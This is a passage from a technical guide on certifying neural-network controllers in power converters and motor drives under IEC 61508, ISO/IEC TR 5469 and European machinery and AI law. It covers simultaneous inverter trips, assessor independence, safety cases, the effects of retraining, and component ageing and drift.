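The trips at Hornsea also spread because every turbine shared the same design. The PFH of a safety function describes a single unit and doesn't account for thousands of copies responding to the same event. If ten thousand 5 kW solar inverters trip together, the grid can lose 50 MW of generation even though each inverter behaved as its certificate requires.

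On the same day in 2019, about 60 British commuter trains of one family shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and drivers could not restart many of them without a technician. In California in August 2016, line faults near the Blue Cut wildfire caused the loss of about 1,200 MW of solar generation. NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, traced about 700 MW of this to inverters that wrongly calculated a frequency below their 57 Hz trip setting from the distorted voltage, when the real frequency had barely changed.

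Using the same weights in many inverters can cause the same kind of simultaneous failure. If a voltage dip makes the network in one inverter overshoot and the inverter trip, the same will happen in every inverter of that model that experiences the dip under similar conditions. Different trip delays can spread out the disconnections, as long as each delay is short enough to protect its converter. Engineers also need to simulate many inverters on one grid, because tests of a single unit on a strong supply will not show the combined effect.

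### When the controller still matters

Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian certification company DNV, argues in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) that nobody needs to understand every calculation in an AI system to judge whether a particular use is acceptable, because independent monitoring, fixed limits and a safe state can contain its errors. This is true of a pump drive with full-sized protection, where overcurrent, overvoltage and unexpected starting each have a measurable limit and a safe response. The assessor can therefore treat the network as a source of arbitrary duty cycles.

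Protection does not always make the network irrelevant to certification. As well as protection, Agrell calls for tests under demanding conditions and an analysis of what happens when the AI is wrong. For a grid-forming inverter, tripping may be the hazard, and the oscillations that cause it may depend on the network's response at hundreds of frequencies. In that case, the assessor needs evidence about the network itself.

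Protection can also intervene when it isn't needed. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS followed TR 5469 to build a safety envelope around a learned motion planner for a robot arm. *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) reports that each protective measure improved safety across 10,000 simulated scenarios, and that combining them all improved it further. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it. The institute considers the lost productivity acceptable for a robot. In a converter that supplies a grid or a ventilator, each needless intervention is a risk, and in process equipment frequent trips can also raise the SIL that the trip function needs.

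For such equipment, a manufacturer can give the network a smaller role, in which a conventional controller holds the voltage and the network may shift the duty cycle by at most 0.05. A separate clamp enforces this limit. In the 48 V converter, a constant shift of 0.05 moves the output by at most 2.4 V before feedback corrects it. A pattern of shifts timed to the filter's resonance can move it further, but if the conventional loop is stable and linear, engineers can calculate the largest deviation any pattern could cause and choose a limit that keeps it harmless. The network then has less freedom to improve the response, but the assessor can analyse the loop without knowing the weights.

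## Getting the design approved and changing it afterwards

Before a converter goes on sale, someone who did not design it has to judge whether each safety function reaches its SIL. IEC 61508 calls this a functional safety assessment. The assessor reads the specification, analyses and test records, questions the engineers, and then accepts the work, accepts it with conditions or rejects it. The 2010 edition of Part 1 demands more independence from the assessor as the SIL rises:

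| SIL | Familiar design | New or unusually complex design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The right-hand column applies when the manufacturer has little experience with similar designs or the technology is new. A trained network in a safety function meets that condition, so a colleague from the same department cannot assess it at SIL 2.

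Finding a competent assessor may be harder than finding an independent one. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, says that safety engineers and AI specialists have rarely worked in each other's fields. An assessor who has never seen a solver proof is unlikely to notice if swapped bounds make every requirement appear proved.

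### The safety manual and the certificate

IEC 61508 requires an assessment but not a certificate. Manufacturers usually pay for a certificate because their customers ask for one. The certificate lists the product and version, the edition of the standard, the safety function and the SIL, and it refers to a safety manual for the conditions of use.

For a learned controller, the manual should identify the weights by their checksum and state the operating region, the permitted range of motor inductance, the required sensor accuracy and the age at which capacitors need replacing. If a customer ignores these conditions, the certificate no longer applies to that installation.

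Customers can easily overestimate what a certificate covers. A SIL 3 certificate for a drive's STO function covers only the removal of torque, so the drive may have any kind of current controller. The certificate also does not give the SIL of the customer's whole safety function. For example, if a guard switch, a safety controller and a drive have PFH values of 4 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁸, each is within the SIL 3 range, but their total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ is only within the SIL 2 range.

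### Arranging the evidence into one argument

For conventional software, the assessor can largely follow the standard's tables of techniques. Several of those techniques achieve little on trained weights, so the manufacturer has to explain why its other evidence is enough. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, recommend a safety case, a document that argues for the safety of a system as a lawyer would argue in court. Among the topics they list for AI is the "defeater", a reason why a claim might be false. A safety case for the 30 A limit in the 48 V converter could include these claims:

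| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 30 A is a safe limit | Hazard analysis and component data | A hot coil is damaged at a lower current |
| The network outputs 0 at a reading of 20 A or more | Solver proof | The proof used the weights before rounding |
| The current then stays below 30 A | Circuit calculation and short-circuit tests | The coil loses inductance at high current |
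| The processor runs the network as proved | FMEDA, checksum and timing analysis | Another program delays access to the memory |
| The converter stays in its operating region | Supply monitor and maintenance limits | Nobody checks the sensor's calibration |

The assessor should refuse a case that leaves any of these defeaters unanswered. The last row needs particular scrutiny, because a proof that holds up to 48 V gives no assurance if the supply can reach 55 V undetected. The assessor should also refuse test accuracy as the main support for a SIL, because the Institution of Engineering and Technology considers it unlikely that tests alone can demonstrate the failure rates that the standards require. Nobody needs to explain individual weights if no claim depends on their meaning.

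The Institution's guidance organises the evidence under ten "pillars", including data, security, human factors and maintenance. It warns that the pillars can conflict. For example, engineers who delete unusual measurements to make training more accurate may remove rare cases that the network needs to handle. In a converter, the deleted measurements could be the only recordings of an overload.

Where a conventional technique does not work, the guidance suggests finding the principle behind it and satisfying that principle in another way. For example, a solver proof can satisfy the principle behind branch coverage. If the manufacturer can find no equivalent, the guidance recommends not using AI in functions that affect safety. The advice is sensible but sets no acceptance thresholds, and the Institution says that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

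A Self-Enforcing Network (SEN), a type of neural network, can estimate the SIL that an AI design might reach. Experts write a reference profile of requirements for each SIL. The developer scores how well the design meets each requirement, and the SEN finds the closest profile and shows which scores influenced the result most. This may help a team find weak points before an assessment. The estimate is not evidence for the safety case, because the profiles come from expert judgement rather than failure records and the developer supplies the scores.

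### Whether anyone has certified a trained network

A search of assessors' guidance, drive makers' safety documents and press coverage of Germany's TÜV inspection companies found no published certificate for a trained network in a safety function, in drives or other equipment, so there is no published SIL or scope to use as a precedent. A certificate may still exist, because certification bodies do not publish everything they issue.

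Certificates exist for some of the software used with a neural network. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions that TensorRT, a tool that converts trained models into running code, is certified. Such a certificate supports confidence in the conversion but doesn't show that the model's outputs are safe.

Juergens (2026) reports in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* that the TÜV companies expect to certify AI soon and that their joint TÜV AI Lab is developing quality criteria and test procedures. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to treat technical reports and specifications on AI as requirements in practice, even though a report such as TR 5469 is only informative. They recommend agreeing on a "profile", a selection of the parts of these documents that apply to the product. For a converter, the profile could leave out most of the material on camera images.

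### European law in December 2026

A product with an IEC 61508 certificate must still meet European law before a manufacturer can sell it in the European Union. Two laws matter most for learned controllers in machinery.

One is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, so the directive still applies in December 2026. The regulation covers machines and the safety components that manufacturers sell for them, such as a drive with built-in STO. It requires a notified body, an assessor appointed by a member state, to examine any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

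The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps training in service plainly fits the term, but a frozen network does not evolve after release and so arguably falls outside it. The drafting history supports this reading, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered all AI systems that ensure safety functions and lawmakers then narrowed the wording. A cautious authority could still argue that training counts as self-evolution, so the manufacturer should ask a notified body before relying on the distinction.

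A frozen network in a safety function may still need assessment by a notified body, because the regulation also lists logic units that ensure safety functions. Manufacturers can assess these units themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (those officially recognised in European law) that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised machinery standard yet covers trained networks.

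The other law is the AI Act of 2024. It defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment, so a network with frozen weights can still count as one. The strict rules apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain products if the law on those products requires an outside assessment. Freezing the weights can affect whether a network is high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to safety components in machinery. Instead, Article 3 of the Omnibus requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

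The Commission has until August 2028 to do so. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that machinery meanwhile lacks binding rules on matters such as data governance. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the interim, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one such standard has been published, on quality management.

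The gap matters less for a drive than for their example, a forklift that uses AI to detect people. The general duty to make control systems safe still applies, and IEC 61800-5-2 already covers the drive's conventional safety functions. But a manufacturer that puts a neural network inside one of those functions in 2027 will not know which data and documentation rules the product must meet a year later.

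Most learned controllers will stay outside the safety functions, but they may still be safety components under the AI Act of 2024, which also counts a part as one if its failure endangers people. A current controller backed by full-sized independent protection can fail without endangering anyone, and the hazard analysis can show this.

Solar inverters are not machinery, but those that support the grid may fall under a different category of the AI Act. Myklebust and colleagues note that the Act also lists AI safety components used to manage and operate the electricity supply as high-risk. According to European Parliament Research, these rules apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in the remaining regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

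### What retraining does to the evidence

Suppose the 48 V converter is on sale, field records show that its network reacts too slowly to overloads, and the engineers want to retrain the network with 500 new recordings. IEC 61508-3 first requires an impact analysis, which identifies everything the change could affect. The engineers then reverify the changed module and the affected ones, and run regression tests to check that whatever worked before still works.

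In conventional software this procedure saves effort. If a programmer corrects the overcurrent routine and can show that the voltage routine shares no data with it, the old evidence for voltage regulation stands. That argument fails for a network because of how training works. At each step, the training program changes every weight *w* according to

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *E* is the average error and η is a small step size. The derivative ∂*E*/∂*w* measures how much the error depends on that weight. It is zero if, for example, the hidden unit concerned is off in every recording used in that step. Over a whole training run, almost every unit is on at some point, so almost every weight changes.

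Even a change to one weight can affect the controller under conditions it was not meant to change. Suppose a hidden unit outputs zero up to 8 A and the current minus 8 above that. To reduce the duty cycle during an overload, training lowers this unit's weight in the output by 0.01. At 20 A the unit outputs 12, so the duty cycle falls by 0.12, as intended. But at a normal load of 10 A the unit outputs 2, so the duty cycle also falls by 0.02. This shifts the converter's output by 0.02 × 48 = 0.96 V before feedback corrects it, almost ten times the 0.1 V tolerance. Other weights may change to compensate, but confirming that they did requires a new check.

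For a network, then, the changed module is the whole control law. The 2010 edition highly recommends revalidating the complete system only from SIL 3, but the manufacturer of a learned controller should do so at any SIL. Much of the work can run without an engineer:

| Evidence | After retraining | Can a computer rerun it? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the inference code | Remains valid if the code is the same | Not needed |
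| Execution time | Remains valid for the same code and network size | Yes, as a quick check |
| Proofs of output limits | Void | Yes |
| Comparison with the baseline | Void | Yes |
| Share of dangerous bit flips | Void | Yes, overnight |
| Simulated load steps and faults | Void | Yes |
| Lyapunov stability proof | Void | Yes, but the search for a new function may fail |
| Tests on the power bench | Void | Partly |
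| Failure-free hours in the field | Count restarts at zero | No |

The Institution of Engineering and Technology suggests running automated regression tests against the original pass criteria. Keeping the original criteria is important because a team under pressure may be tempted to relax a limit that the new network narrowly misses. The tests also become less useful if engineers add every failed test to the training data, because the network then passes those cases only because it was trained on them. The independent team's hidden scenarios therefore have to stay hidden after each release.

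The biggest setback from retraining is the loss of accumulated field hours. A fleet of 1,000 drives needs 125 days to collect the three million failure-free hours that support a SIL 2 claim. A manufacturer that retrains every quarter collects only 1,000 × 91 × 24 = 2.2 million hours before the count restarts, so it never reaches the target.

Engineers can design some evidence to remain valid after retraining. For this reason, a guarantee that covers every network within an error tolerance is more useful over a product's life than one that covers a single set of weights. For example, the tube MPC that Schwan and colleagues used as a baseline tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the duty cycle, and their network's largest error was 0.073. If a retrained network's largest error is 0.08, the closed-loop guarantee still holds, and the engineers only have to rerun the comparison.

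ISO/IEC recommends planning during development for later changes, with a "model change protocol" that lists the foreseeable reasons for a change and the actions that follow. The protocol should include delivery of the new weights. If the power fails halfway through an update, the memory may hold half of the old weights and half of the new ones, a combination nobody has tested even though each number is valid. The drive can avoid this by writing the new file to spare memory and verifying its checksum before switching to it while the motor is at rest.

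An attacker can recalculate a checksum after altering the weights, so the file also needs a digital signature, which only the manufacturer can produce. The Institution's guidance also warns against accidentally loading a configuration meant for a different machine, so the scaling constants and the product type belong in the same signed file as the weights. From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded to a machine, with each entry available for five years.

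### When the converter changes but the network does not

A frozen network can become unsafe as the converter ages or after technicians repair it, because the safety evidence may not cover the changed converter. The manufacturer should treat aging and repairs as modifications too, and work out in advance how much the converter can change before the evidence no longer applies.

Capacitors lose capacitance as they age. The specification for the 48 V converter limits the voltage rise to 0.6 V when the load drops from 10 A to 2 A. During that drop, about 0.0027 coulombs flow into the capacitor, whatever the controller does. A new 4.5 millifarad capacitor just meets the limit, but after losing 20 per cent of its capacitance it lets the voltage rise by 0.0027 ÷ 0.0036 = 0.75 V. Retraining the controller cannot correct this. The designer has to fit about 5.6 millifarads at the start, so that 4.5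 remain after a 20 per cent loss, and require replacement before the loss reaches 20 per cent.

Sensors drift as well. The 20 A threshold left a margin of 0.4 A below the 30 A limit. If the current sensor reads 2 per cent too low, a reading of 20 A means a true current of 20.4 A, which uses up the margin. At 5 per cent, the current can peak at 30.7 A even though the network still meets its proved requirement. The safety manual therefore has to set a calibration limit below 2 per cent. If the sensor drifts by 0.5 per cent a year, a technician needs to check it at least every three years or so.

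Replacing the sensor can cause the same problem suddenly. ISO/IEC gives a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as an example of data drift, in which the inputs in service no longer resemble those used in training. A technician might think the new sensor is identical to the old one. The drive can check the new sensor by comparing its reading with zero while the switches are off, which detects a wrong bias but not a wrong scale.

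A replacement motor changes the control loop. If the new motor has half the inductance, the same voltage changes its current twice as fast, which roughly doubles the gain of the current loop. The guaranteed margin in Junnarkar and colleagues' example only covers gains up to 1.43 times the original, so a similar guarantee would no longer apply. Many drives already measure the motor's inductance during commissioning. Ordinary code could prevent the drive from starting if the measured value is outside the range in the safety manual.

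The changes that are hardest to notice leave every measurement the same. The ISO/IEC report calls this concept drift and gives the example of a safety distance that becomes too short because someone has increased the speed of a machine. Fitting a different gearbox to a drive can have the same effect. The motor still turns at the permitted 100 revolutions per minute, but the tool now moves twice as fast. No analysis of the network can reveal this, so the customer's maintenance procedure has to include the gearbox in its impact analysis.

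Myklebust and colleagues propose a separate component that monitors an AI system's inputs, outputs and performance, and a human supervisor who decides whether to retrain the AI system. A converter makes 10,000 decisions a second, too many for a human to supervise individually. A weekly report on overshoot and trips would be enough for the supervisor to detect slow ageing, while the hardware protection deals with sudden faults.

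### Learning in service

The classification table in the ISO/IEC report allows a network to keep learning, and so adapt as the converter ages, only at usage level D, where the AI has no effect on a safety function. According to the report, continuous improvement undermines verification because the network's behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. The Institution of Engineering and Technology reaches the same conclusion from the modification procedure. A network that updates its weights in each control cycle would change 36 million times an hour, and the standards require an impact assessment and renewed verification before a changed system returns to service.

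The restriction is easy to understand at levels A and B, where the network is part of the safety function or helped to create it. At level C the network only influences how often the protection acts, but that can still invalidate the design. In the pump drive example, an increase from one demand in 11 years to one a month raised the requirement for the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 3. A learning controller could cause that increase years after the assessment if it learns to operate close to the voltage limit because the pump brakes faster there.

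Reinforcement learning adds the danger of random exploration, which the ISO/IEC report warns about when the process has not been isolated from its hazards. On a running converter, each experiment applies voltage to a motor.

The rule is probably too strict for some level C designs. If the manufacturer has assumed that the network may output anything at any time, and has sized the protection for frequent demands, then the design already covers any case that learning could produce. Such a controller would qualify as an ordinary control system under IEC 61508-1. But the table in TR 5469 makes no exception for it, so the manufacturer would have to persuade the assessor that IEC 61508-1 should take precedence over TR 5469, which is only informative.

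An easier solution is to adapt the controller without changing its weights. Ordinary code can estimate the capacitance from the voltage rise after each load step, keep the estimate between 4.5 and 5.6 millifarads, and pass it to the frozen network as an extra input. The controller then responds differently as the capacitor ages, but its control law stays the same. Engineers can test and prove it in advance for the whole range, provided they include cases where the estimate is wrong.
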